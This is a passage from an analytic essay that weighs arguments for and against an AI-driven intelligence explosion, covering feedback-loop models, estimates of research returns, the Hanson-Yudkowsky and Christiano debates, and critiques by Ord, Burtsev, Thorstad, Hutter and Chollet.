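In another respect the calculation is cautious, because it starts from today's pace. The millions of AI researchers that one company's chips might run would probably speed up progress as soon as they started work. Chan and colleagues suggest imagining the reverse. If today's AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, or researchers who worked at a tenth of the speed, progress would probably slow dramatically.

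### Why software might run ahead of hardware

AI could also speed up its own development by improving the chips it runs on. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops: software, where an AI system might find a better training method; chip technology, where it might design a better chip; and chip production, where it might help to make more chips.

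The software loop is by far the fastest because the other two have to wait for new chips, not because chips are hard to improve. Forethought reports that each doubling of the total spent on developing computer hardware has historically halved the cost of computing power about seven times, or about five times for the kind of chip used in AI. These figures may be somewhat too high, but they are above most estimates for software.

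Software is therefore like the prompt neutrons in Fermi's reactor, and hardware is like the delayed ones. If *r* is above 1 for software alone, the loop can accelerate without waiting for factories. If sustaining the acceleration also requires more and better chips, the speed of manufacturing and construction will limit it.

Chan and colleagues give further reasons to expect companies to automate AI research before most other work. AI research happens mainly on computers and has many clear measures of success, and AI companies know their own work better than anyone else's. These companies also have a strong commercial motive, since the first to succeed could pull ahead of its rivals.

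Feedback loops are common in technology, and most don't lead to explosive growth. For decades, faster computers have helped engineers design even faster ones, but people have done much of the remaining work. Chan and colleagues think AI research could be different because AI systems would take over a growing share of the process, so each improvement would speed up more of it.

The workforce could also grow at an unprecedented rate. The price of a given level of performance from a language model has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a fixed budget would buy a hundred times as many equally able AI researchers within about eight months to two years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. Part of the fall in price came from cheaper hardware, so software improvements alone would take longer.

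### How large the jump might be

A tenfold pace matters much more if it lasts a year than if it lasts a week. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and a colleague, Tom Houlden, tried to estimate how far progress would go before it ran into limits. They simulated what happens after a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much research labour, while its stock of chips stays the same.

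In the simulation, having 30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times faster, makes software progress about 15 times faster. The gain is not 900-fold because researchers also need computing power for experiments. Labour and computing power contribute equally to research in the simulation, so multiplying the speed of thought by 30 multiplies the pace of progress by only the square root of 30, about 5.5. Multiplying the number of researchers by 30 multiplies the pace by only about 2.8, because some of them duplicate each other's work.

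Two surveys of AI researchers suggested speed-ups of roughly 10 and 20 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a middle estimate of 8 times, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because less capable AI systems would have found the easiest improvements before full automation.

The pace of progress after the initial jump depends on *r*. After allowing for the fixed supply of chips, the researchers' middle estimate of *r* is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That gives roughly a 60% chance that progress keeps accelerating, at least for a while.

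Davidson and Houlden then had to guess how much better software could get. A person's lifetime of learning takes the equivalent of perhaps 10²⁴ calculations. They suppose that training the first fully automated AI researcher takes about 10²⁸, so training could become ten thousand times more efficient before it matched human learning. The brain probably isn't at the limit of efficiency either. It has around 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about a billion seconds of experience in 30 years. By the standards of language models, that is very little data for a network of its size. Evolution was also limited to slow cells that mostly respond to their neighbours. From such considerations, they put the limit between a million and ten million billion times the efficiency of the first fully automated researchers, though they admit this involves a fair amount of guesswork.

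In the simulation, *r* falls steadily as the software improves and reaches zero at the limit. If it starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings that were possible at the start. Progress therefore speeds up, passes a peak and slows down. These are the resulting probabilities, with progress measured in years at the recent rate:

| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
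|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

The recent rate of progress comes from both more computing power and better software, and in the simulation each accounts for half. Software alone therefore has to make six years' worth of advances to produce three years of overall progress. Any new chips that arrived in the meantime would add to the total.

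The first version of ChatGPT came about three years after GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page. Forethought thinks another advance of that size, starting from systems that already matched the best human AI researchers, would produce AI significantly superhuman in many broad fields. Six years of progress might turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers, each thinking at 30 times human speed, into 30 million much more capable ones thinking at 120 times human speed.

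These forecasts are milder than some earlier ones. Bostrom found it plausible that AI could pass from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks, and Yudkowsky thought it might take only seconds. Davidson and Houlden think progress over a whole year could easily be more than three times as fast as today and might be more than ten times as fast, but won't be 30 times as fast without a radically new approach to AI. Their argument depends on speeding up ordinary research rather than on one machine rewriting itself overnight.

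Davidson and Houlden's percentages are only as reliable as the ranges they chose, and they put little faith in the specific numbers. In a version of the simulation where AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to 32%, largely because that version starts with a higher *r* and more room for improvement.

Progress could also surge without self-sustaining acceleration. In the earlier Forethought report, Eth and Davidson supposed that software initially becomes twice as good in a month and that *r* is only 0.7. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but the software still becomes about 30 times better within a year, perhaps as large a gain as AI systems now make in a year from software and hardware together. If *r* were 3, successive doublings would take about 30, 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. Eth and Davidson consider a software-driven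 explosion "at least decently likely", but they don't claim to be confident either way.

### What has to be true

The equations produce a sharp takeoff only if *r* stays above 1 for long enough. Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation assumes that *r* stays constant through nine doublings, although *r* must eventually fall as software approaches its physical limits. If those limits are far away, this assumption hardly affects the result. But if the first automated researchers already use most of the good ideas available for today's chips, the acceleration could end after a few doublings.

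The equations also treat better software as if it meant more researchers. This is straightforward when an improvement makes a system cheaper to run, because the company can run more copies, but less clear when it makes the system more capable. Chan and colleagues assume that a system whose training is twice as efficient is worth twice as much labour, and call this assumption potentially questionable. It could be wrong in either direction, because a better researcher might be worth far more than two ordinary ones on a problem that needs unusual insight, but hardly more than one on a routine problem.

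Chan and colleagues' calculation leaves out shortages of computing power and data. Forethought's simulation includes a fixed supply of chips, but it assumes that extra thinking can partly make up for missing experiments. If it can't, millions of AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for results, and the rate of improvement would depend on the number of experiments rather than the number of researchers. The estimates of *r* come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so we can't use them to tell whether extra thinking can make up for missing experiments.

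The simulation also assumes that nobody slows the process down to understand the new systems, check that they are safe or deal with legal risks. A company might well slow down for these reasons, or a government might require it to. The argument for a sharp takeoff is about what the technology would allow, and people could still choose to go more slowly.

The argument also depends on full automation, because the step from *E* to *mA* works only if no essential part of the research still needs a person. Suppose AI systems do everything except choose which large experiments to run, and a committee of people needs a week for each choice. Better software then produces more proposals, but the loop can't go faster than the committee. The company would have a strong incentive to automate the committee's job too. But if the remaining human jobs disappear one at a time over several years, much of the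 speed-up will arrive before the last one goes, and full automation may bring a smaller jump than the simulations suggest.

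## The case for fast growth without a sharp break

If AI systems take over research gradually, progress could become extremely fast without a sudden jump. The older arguments for this rest on how technology spreads and how useful imperfect versions of it are. A newer, mathematical argument starts from how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes.

### Many small improvements

Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky's view in late 2008, in a series of blog posts later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He observed that tools often help to improve other tools. He then imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools are so good at improving other tools that it plans to keep every improvement to itself, use its better tools to build still better ones, and emerge only when it can undercut most industries. Hanson thought such bursts of mutual improvement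 usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

The closest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. Engelbart's team pursued this plan for years, and in 1968 it gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with email, video conferencing and hypertext. Few groups have had such a head start with such a general technology. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up, and its tools don't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools.

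Hanson's explanation was that a tool needs "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of people who build and use it. He doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled forward in time to see modern software. Ideas also spread between rivals, who copy the best product and design to the same standards, so the leader is seldom far ahead.

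Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had left out how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. His objection to the example is fair, because Engelbart's tools helped his engineers write, store and share their work, but the engineers still did the thinking. An AI that does the thinking would speed up much more of the job.

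The point about leaks is harder to answer. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* compares research projects to cars (DSA stands for "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to overpower everyone else). A leading project that makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and takes the rest from public research is like a car that gets most of its acceleration from a wind that also pushes its rivals. If that project is three years ahead and the whole field speeds up tenfold, the second project needs less than four months to reach the leader's current position.

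But the leader would still be ahead by as much progress as now takes three years, and it might do a lot with that lead in four months. Hanson's argument is also more about who will lead than about how fast the field will move. If millions of AI researchers produced the thousands of small insights, they could accumulate very quickly even if no company leapt ahead of the others.

### Weaker systems come first

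The AI researcher Paul Christiano revisited some of Hanson's arguments in a 2018 post and added new ones, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. His basic argument is that a worse version of something is easier to build than the best version, so somebody will build the worse version first. An AI slightly worse than an extremely powerful one would have almost as large an effect, so weaker systems will already have transformed the economy by the time the strongest ones arrive.

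Christiano, quoted by the research project AI Impacts, calls takeoff "slow" if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The name is misleading, because doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, which is faster than the world economy has ever grown. At its recent rate of roughly 3% a year, it takes about 23 years to double. Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries.

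Christiano's essay *Hyperbolic growth* shows how fast "slow" growth could be. In its example, the world economy doubles over the 20 years ending in 2025, then over ten years, five, two and one, and then over the six months ending in June 2043. This easily passes the test for "slow" growth, because output more than doubles in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins.

The best-known counterexample is the difference between chimpanzees and people. A chimpanzee's brain has most of what a human brain has, but chimpanzees can't do even a small part of the work of building a spacecraft. Christiano thinks this is weak evidence about AI, because evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science. AI developers are always trying to make their systems useful, so the systems should gain useful general abilities as soon as these are within reach.

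In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky answered that the example shows what is possible, whatever evolution was selecting for. A fairly small change to a primate brain opened up hundreds of new fields at once, he argued, and AI developers might stumble on a similar change. Since then, AI companies have sold a long series of imperfect models that people found useful. This fits Christiano's picture better, but it doesn't rule out such a change later.

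They also disagreed about self-improvement. Christiano expects AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point of his reactor example, in which a tiny change decides whether the reaction dies away or grows. Christiano's reply seems stronger. He argues that when AI starts to contribute more to research than people do, the two contributions will be about equal, and progress might then double in speed over a year, then over six months, then over three. A system that doubles its ability every ten seconds could take the lead only if nobody had used the slower systems that came before it. He accepts that this could happen, for instance if people refused to let AI speed up AI research and later changed their minds. He still puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

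Yudkowsky doubts the economic test more strongly. He pointed out that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the wait for it has other causes. Laws also stop people from building houses that better technology would make cheaper. World output might therefore stay close to its usual trend until an AI was powerful enough to ignore such obstacles.

The test can also fail when AI improves smoothly. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy whose AI-driven part grows much faster than the rest but is too small to affect total output until just before it dominates. Suppose the AI-driven part starts at 0.1% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else stays level. Total output is up about 10% after two years, has doubled after three, and is 11 times its original size after four. The first one-year doubling begins early in the third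 year, when output has risen only about 12%, so no four-year doubling comes before it. With the other assumptions unchanged, the test fails whenever the AI-driven part grows more than about threefold a year.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

If the doubling times in Christiano's series kept halving, world output would become infinite around the end of 2043. Many models of the feedback loop also predict infinite growth by a finite date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) finds that it is harder for a real process to behave this way than the usual equations suggest.

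In the usual equation, d*A*/d*t* = *A*^*k*, nothing lies between exponential growth, where *k* is 1, and a mathematical singularity, where *k* is even slightly higher. But that is only because the equation uses a power of *A*, the measure of AI ability. Ord replaces the power with any positive function *f*(*A*). Climbing a small distance d*A* then takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*), so the time needed to climb from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity is

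∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), taken from *A*₀ to ∞

If this total is finite, *A* has a mathematical singularity. If the total is infinite, *A* never gets there. For the equation

d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*

the total is infinite, although *A* grows faster than any exponential. With a suitable unit of time, *A* might go from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in four years, and to about 4.3 billion in the fifth. Every value is finite, however long the process continues.

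Ord suggests that such an equation could arise if each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of AI researchers, because they benefit a little from each other's work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred the same equation in 2003, partly because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord admits that only a narrow range of equations lies between exponential growth and a singularity, and that growth could leave that range if researchers duplicate each other's work or run short of easy ideas.

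A rising growth rate therefore does not prove that a singularity is coming. If some measure of ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity.

### A loop that runs in steps

Ord's second argument gives much more reason to expect such growth. The equations above treat improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain in ability immediately helped to produce the next, but each pass through a real feedback loop takes time. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the feedback gets louder in steps of that length. In AI, the steps vary widely in length. A system might rewrite the software that gives a model its tools and instructions in seconds, but a better training method takes months to produce a better model,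 and a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology might take decades.

Ord calls the duration of one trip round the loop the generation time, and it affects whether growth can reach infinity. Under the equation d*A*/d*t* = *A*², *A* starts at 1 and reaches infinity after one year. If the same improvement instead arrives in yearly steps, so that each year *A* rises by *A*², it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in five years. This is very fast, but *A* stays finite after any finite number of steps.

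A singularity is possible only if the steps get shorter. Let *T*ₙ be the time taken by the *n*th trip round the loop and Δ*A*ₙ the gain in ability from it. Ord's theorem is that *A* has a singularity if and only if

Σ*T*ₙ converges and Σ Δ*A*ₙ diverges to +∞

In words, infinitely many trips must fit into a finite time, and their gains must add up to more than any finite amount. With only finitely many trips, the total gain is finite. With infinitely many, ability still levels off if the gains shrink too quickly, as in 1 + ½ + ¼ + ….

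A singularity requires both conditions, so growth can be extremely fast without one. Suppose the first trip takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The total time grows without limit, so there can be no singularity. Yet if *A* starts at 1 and each trip multiplies it by 2^*A*, it reaches a number with 620 digits after four trips, in just over two years.

Now suppose the *n*th trip takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/*n* to *A*. Both conditions hold, so there is a singularity, but it arrives after about a hundred years. In the first thirteen and a half years, *A* rises by only about 14. The theorem determines whether a curve ever becomes vertical, but it gives very little information about how fast the curve rises before then.

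### Doublings that reach infinity in four years

Ord illustrates the effect of shorter steps with a simple version of the loop that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over improving them. Each time the computers double in speed, the researchers do too, so the next doubling takes half as long. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. The whole infinite series of doublings takes four years.

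The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that a singularity doesn't require speeds to double with each generation. The steps still shrink quickly enough if the *n*th generation of computers is *n*² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only *n* times as fast.

In practice, chips have needed ever more researchers and money to keep improving, and factories can't retool in an afternoon. Suppose that no doubling can take less than three months. The two versions then run as follows:

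| Years since the start | Speed with no minimum time | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 |
| 4.75 | – | 256 |
| 5.75 | – | 4,096 |

Computer speeds are the same in the versions for the first 3.75 years. After that, the version with a minimum doubling time settles into four doublings a year, so computers become 16 times faster every year. At the original pace, a 16-fold improvement takes eight years.

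Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero, and the length of a training run is one obstacle. In the course he considers more plausible, progress starts at the speed of human research, accelerates as AI shortens each generation, and then continues at a much higher but steady percentage rate once generations can't get any shorter. Eventually ability levels off as the system approaches some limit.

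The pace at which progress stops accelerating depends on how long each trip round the loop takes and how much it improves the software. In Chan and colleagues' 17-month calculation, the ninth doubling of software quality takes only half a month. If each trip took at least a month and could at most double the software's quality, progress would stop accelerating at about 4.5 times its starting pace. If each trip could improve quality fourfold, progress could reach nine times its starting pace.

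Ord's result makes an infinite rise in AI ability much less believable, but a much smaller rise could still overwhelm a society. He points out that even if progress became ten times faster and then stopped accelerating, it could be dangerously fast. Companies, courts and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond.

The choice of measure can also produce a vertical line on a graph. A system that makes one mistake per hundred hours of work averages 100 hours between failures. If it stopped making mistakes, that average would become infinite, although the system would only have become perfectly reliable at one kind of work. Ord gives the same warning about time horizons, the measure of task length used by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. An infinite time horizon on routine computer tasks wouldn't show that a system was creative or learned efficiently.

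### Delays, and improvements that spread

The delay in the loop also limits how quickly an advantage can grow. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models AI research with a reproduction number, like the number of people whom each infected person infects:

*R* = *χa*/*σ*

Here *a* is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, *χ* is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones if *R* is above 1, and its effect fades if *R* is below 1. Suppose *a* is 3 and *σ* is 2. If half the benefit survives, *R* is 0.75. If better testing and deployment raise the share to 80%, *R* rises to 1.2 even though the AI itself is no cleverer.

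More chips and researchers speed up progress in this model, but they can't make a small advantage grow at a rate above (ln *R*)/*τ*, where *τ* is the delay before an improvement helps with further research. If *R* is 1.5 and the delay is six months, an advantage can grow at most 1.5-fold every six months, or 2.25-fold a year. Cutting the delay to three months raises the limit to about fivefold a year.

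That may sound reassuring, but a six-month delay doesn't guarantee a gentle passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. Burtsev simulated the passage with different strengths of feedback (*a*) and the same six-month delay:

| Strength of feedback (*a*) | Years to human-level AI | Years to superintelligence | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
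| 3 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

With the strongest feedback, the whole passage takes less time than one cycle of the loop, because improvements already under way are enough to complete it. With *a* at 0.5, *R* never rises above 1, but superintelligence still arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. These dates aren't forecasts, because Burtsev chose the feedback strengths to show different kinds of behaviour, and nobody has measured them. He also assumed the levels that count as human-level AI and superintelligence.

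The model also complicates Hanson's argument about leaks, because the leaks that stop one company from pulling away could speed up all of them. Suppose each improvement at one laboratory leads to further improvements worth 0.6 as much there and 0.5 as much at a rival, and the rival's improvements have the same effect. Neither laboratory could sustain the process alone, since 0.6 is below 1. Together they produce 1.1 units of improvement for every unit they started with, then 1.21, and so on. In Burtsev's simulations, a group of laboratories that shared their advances freely went from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while a more secretive group took 6.1 years, even though the open group put in less effort and had a longer delay.

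## The case that self-improvement will slow down

In Ord's and Burtsev's models, the time each round of self-improvement takes limits how fast AI can improve. Other critics doubt that self-improvement would stay strong enough to carry AI far beyond human ability. They expect each improvement to help less with the next, or something outside the process to hold it back.

### How much growth an explosion needs

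The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most systematic version of this case in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the claim that growth would then keep accelerating until they were thousands of times as intelligent as people. In one of Bostrom's illustrations of such growth, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim this strong starts with a low probability, so its defenders need very good evidence.

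He gives world population as a warning. It rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projected in 2019 that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Large accelerations also have precedents. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes Hanson's estimates that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. Two such changes in all of history make the idea of a third less extraordinary, though they don't make one likely in any particular decade.

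A smaller claim also needs less evidence. Thorstad concedes that harder problems may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Ten years of AI progress in one year might go no further than that. His argument is therefore much stronger against Bostrom's illustration than against Chan and colleagues' milder definition of an explosion.

Thorstad then examines two defences of the stronger claim. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person, suggesting that a fairly small difference in ability allowed Turing to design a computer when the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it can't show that gains would continue through many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that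 Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably cleverer than Turing but designed no computers.

Chip companies came to need about 18 times as much research to keep doubling the capacity of computers every 18 months. Bostrom had supposed that this research effort was roughly constant, which would have meant that improvement gets easier as systems get better.

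Both criticisms seem right, but they weaken the newer models less because those models already assume that improvements get harder to find. Thorstad notes that some defenders make this assumption, but he doesn't estimate whether the growing difficulty would outweigh the growing supply of AI researchers.

### Whether ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. Better researchers will make more discoveries, just as better anglers catch more fish, but they will still deplete the supply.

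The main evidence comes from the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They treat growth as a product:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

To estimate the number of researchers, they mostly divide research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. If growth stays level while the number of researchers rises, research productivity must have fallen. In the 2017 version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues report these changes:

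| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

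The drug figures are the crudest, because they count a minor drug the same as a major one. Drug research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered. Some other fields did not show a steady decline either. Measured by years of life saved per publication, cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and then less so. By one measure, research on cotton yields became more productive over the whole period.

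People who expect an explosion can use the same data. The equation behind the paper is

growth rate of *A* = *α* × *A*^(−*β*) × *S*

where *A* is the quality of the technology, *S* is the number of researchers and *α* is a constant. As before, *β* is how quickly improvements get harder to find. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while research productivity fell by about 7% a year, so *β* is 7/35, or 0.2. For the whole economy it is 3.4. Chip research lost productivity quickly only because chips improved so much. Each doubling of density made the next one about 2^0.2, or 1.15, times as hard.

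In the past, companies had to recruit the extra researchers. If the technology did its own research, each doubling of *A* might also double *S*. With a *β* of 0.2, twenty doublings would then make further progress 16 times as hard, but the workforce would be a million times as large, so progress would accelerate enormously. With a *β* of 3.4, each doubling would make the next more than ten times as hard while only doubling the workforce, so progress would slow down.

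Thorstad warns that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many cycles. That is true, but the research workforce compounds too, and the outcome depends on whether it grows faster than productivity falls. Answering this for AI requires separate estimates for AI software, because the figures for chips and corn don't carry over. Better corn does no research, and doubling a chip's density doesn't automatically double the number of researchers.

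The contrast between chips and the economy doesn't depend much on how Bloom and colleagues measured wages. When they tried two other measures in an online appendix, *β* stayed at 0.2 for chips and fell to about 2.5 for the economy.

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find*, dispute Bloom and colleagues' interpretation with evidence from American agriculture. They point out that Bloom's paper defines ideas so that a constant flow of them produces a constant percentage rate of growth. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that this is a convenient definition and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title.

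Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, count patents instead. They find that American firms' patents per dollar of research have risen since 1977. A firm that spent 10% more on research typically obtained about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8% more by the mid-2010s. Patents are still about as closely linked to a firm's growth as before, but other influences have held growth back.

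Many ideas are never patented, so patents are an imperfect measure, and Fort and colleagues don't claim that the extra spending caused the extra patents. If they are right, though, the sceptics' case depends less on a shortage of ideas than on whatever stops ideas from producing growth. Many AI researchers might then find plenty of ideas but speed up economic growth much less.

The mathematical results of 2026 also complicate the fishing analogy. Thorstad says the pond empties because of the nature of the problems, not the agents who work on them. Yet OpenAI's model solved hundreds of open problems, so a new kind of researcher can find a lot that earlier ones missed. The pond may still empty again. Of the 68 conjectures on the mathematician Thomas Bloom's list, 51 were still open at the end of October.

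### How much one slow step matters

Thorstad's third argument is that a single bottleneck can hold up the whole process. Under Amdahl's law, an algorithm can never run more than ten times as fast if a tenth of its work can't be sped up. Mines, power stations and chip factories will also be hard to speed up thousands of times overnight.

A tenfold speed-up would still be dramatic. Suppose that developing a better model takes nine months of thinking and one month of waiting that faster thinking can't shorten. If AI systems did the thinking almost instantly, the work would take about one month instead of ten. Better AI systems would then barely speed it up further until somebody shortened the wait. The wait limits how far progress can accelerate, but still allows several years of advances in a few months.

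Bottlenecks can also move, because able researchers look for ways around them, as Yudkowsky argued. But Thorstad is right that we can't assume they will always succeed. Computing power for experiments is the most obvious bottleneck they might fail to get around.

### Whether more computing power brings more intelligence

Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a 2022 study in which Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil. In each field, exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear improvement in performance.

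Whether improvement looks linear or exponential depends partly on the scale. In chess, a 400-point rating advantage means roughly ten-to-one odds. A program that gains 400 points every ten years improves linearly on the rating scale, but its odds against a fixed opponent become ten times better each decade. Thorstad invited defenders of the intelligence explosion to produce a plausible measure that rises exponentially, and there is now at least one candidate. METR reported in 2025 that the length of task an AI system could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years. Ord's warning against reading too much into such time horizons still applies.

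The useful measure for the feedback loop is how much more research a better system does. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling software quality is equivalent to doubling research labour. With values of 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*, they get a tenfold acceleration in 17 months. If labour grew only with the square root of quality, the rate of improvement would change in proportion to *A*^(*λ*/2 − *β*). The same values would then give an exponent of −0.31, and progress would fade. Thorstad's objection is therefore serious, even if his examples don't prove it.

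The computer scientist Marcus Hutter argues that an explosion of speed isn't necessarily an explosion of intelligence. If a computer simulated a whole society and ran everything in it faster, the inhabitants would notice no change. If only the thinkers ran faster, they would have more time to reflect on each observation but would receive less new information per hour of thought. At a thousand times human speed, a one-day wait for an experiment would feel like almost three years.

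The distinction between thinking faster and thinking better matters less when a problem mainly needs more thought. Fast thinkers could do a century's worth of mathematics in a few weeks without having better minds. Hutter also thought an explosion was implausible with a fixed amount of computing power, even with better algorithms, but he gave little argument for this. Recent software improvements have repeatedly halved the computing power needed for a given level of ability, so the same chips can do far more than they once could.

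### Civilization as the thing that improves

In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a mind can't become arbitrarily intelligent on its own, because intelligence depends on a body, a culture and a particular set of problems. He wrote that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, and that children who grow up without human company don't develop normal human abilities. He also pointed out that people with exceptional IQs don't gain correspondingly exceptional power over the world.

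Chollet supported this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no method of solving problems does better than chance across all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded. He pointed out that the theorem gives equal weight to worlds in which the past reveals nothing about the future, whereas the real world has patterns. Someone who has seen a coin land heads 150 times and tails 75 times should expect heads about two-thirds of the time, and this way of learning works in a great many situations. Human intelligence, which evolved on the savannah, was general enough to get people to the Moon.

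Yudkowsky also thought that differences between people are a poor guide to what a very different mind could do. He gave the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go and surpassed all human players in three days without studying any of their games. The example is a good answer to the claim that a mind must always absorb a culture before it can surpass it. It is a weaker guide to science, which has no equivalent of Go's rules for determining who has won.

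Chollet's more interesting argument is that civilization as a whole is already improving itself. People use books, computers and institutions to build better ones, much as Evans and colleagues describe. In *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018), Jebari and Lundborg likewise separate an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems using things such as tools. Chollet wrote that civilization's self-improvement has produced roughly linear progress, in part because every advance meets new obstacles. He thought physics, for example, advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the 50 years before. He also thought better brains would make no fundamental difference, because "our brains themselves were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process".

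Yudkowsky replied that the world economy has grown exponentially, but he broadly agreed that science has recently advanced at a steady pace. Steady progress doesn't show that researchers were plentiful, however. According to Bloom and colleagues, chip companies needed 18 times as much research to maintain it. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky guessed that making AI researchers a thousand times faster might speed up progress by only 50 times, though that would still transform the field.

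Adamczewski and Bloom's test also counts against Chollet's claim about brains, at least in mathematics. The models worked only from existing papers and proof-checking software, so the published knowledge needed for at least five of the problems was already available. Nobody had yet given those problems enough thought of the right kind. The result fits the rest of Chollet's argument better, since the models had learned from civilization's written record and used its tools.

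Chollet's 2017 remark that AI systems were "hyper specialized" is now out of date, because a single model can write programs, prove theorems and discuss law. He has since put more emphasis on learning, and in 2019 he proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, after allowing for its prior knowledge and experience. By that definition, one mind can be more intelligent than another in the same surroundings. This allows for machines that learn better than people do, but it doesn't show that each such machine could build an even better one.

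### Upper limits

Self-improvement cannot continue forever. Thorstad notes that the transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, that new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and that packing transistors more tightly makes it harder to avoid overheating. These limits apply first to today's kind of chip. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, less than many light bulbs, so intelligence that uses far less power than a data centre is physically possible. Hutter accepts that the laws of physics will probably prevent infinite computing, but thinks today's computers are so far from those limits that the world could change beyond recognition before computers reach them.

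Intelligence itself might also have a maximum. In noughts and crosses, a player who never makes a mistake can't get any better, however fast they think. Chess has a perfect strategy too, although no computer could search through every possible game to find it. Hutter and Shane Legg, another computer scientist, extended this idea to all problems with a score:

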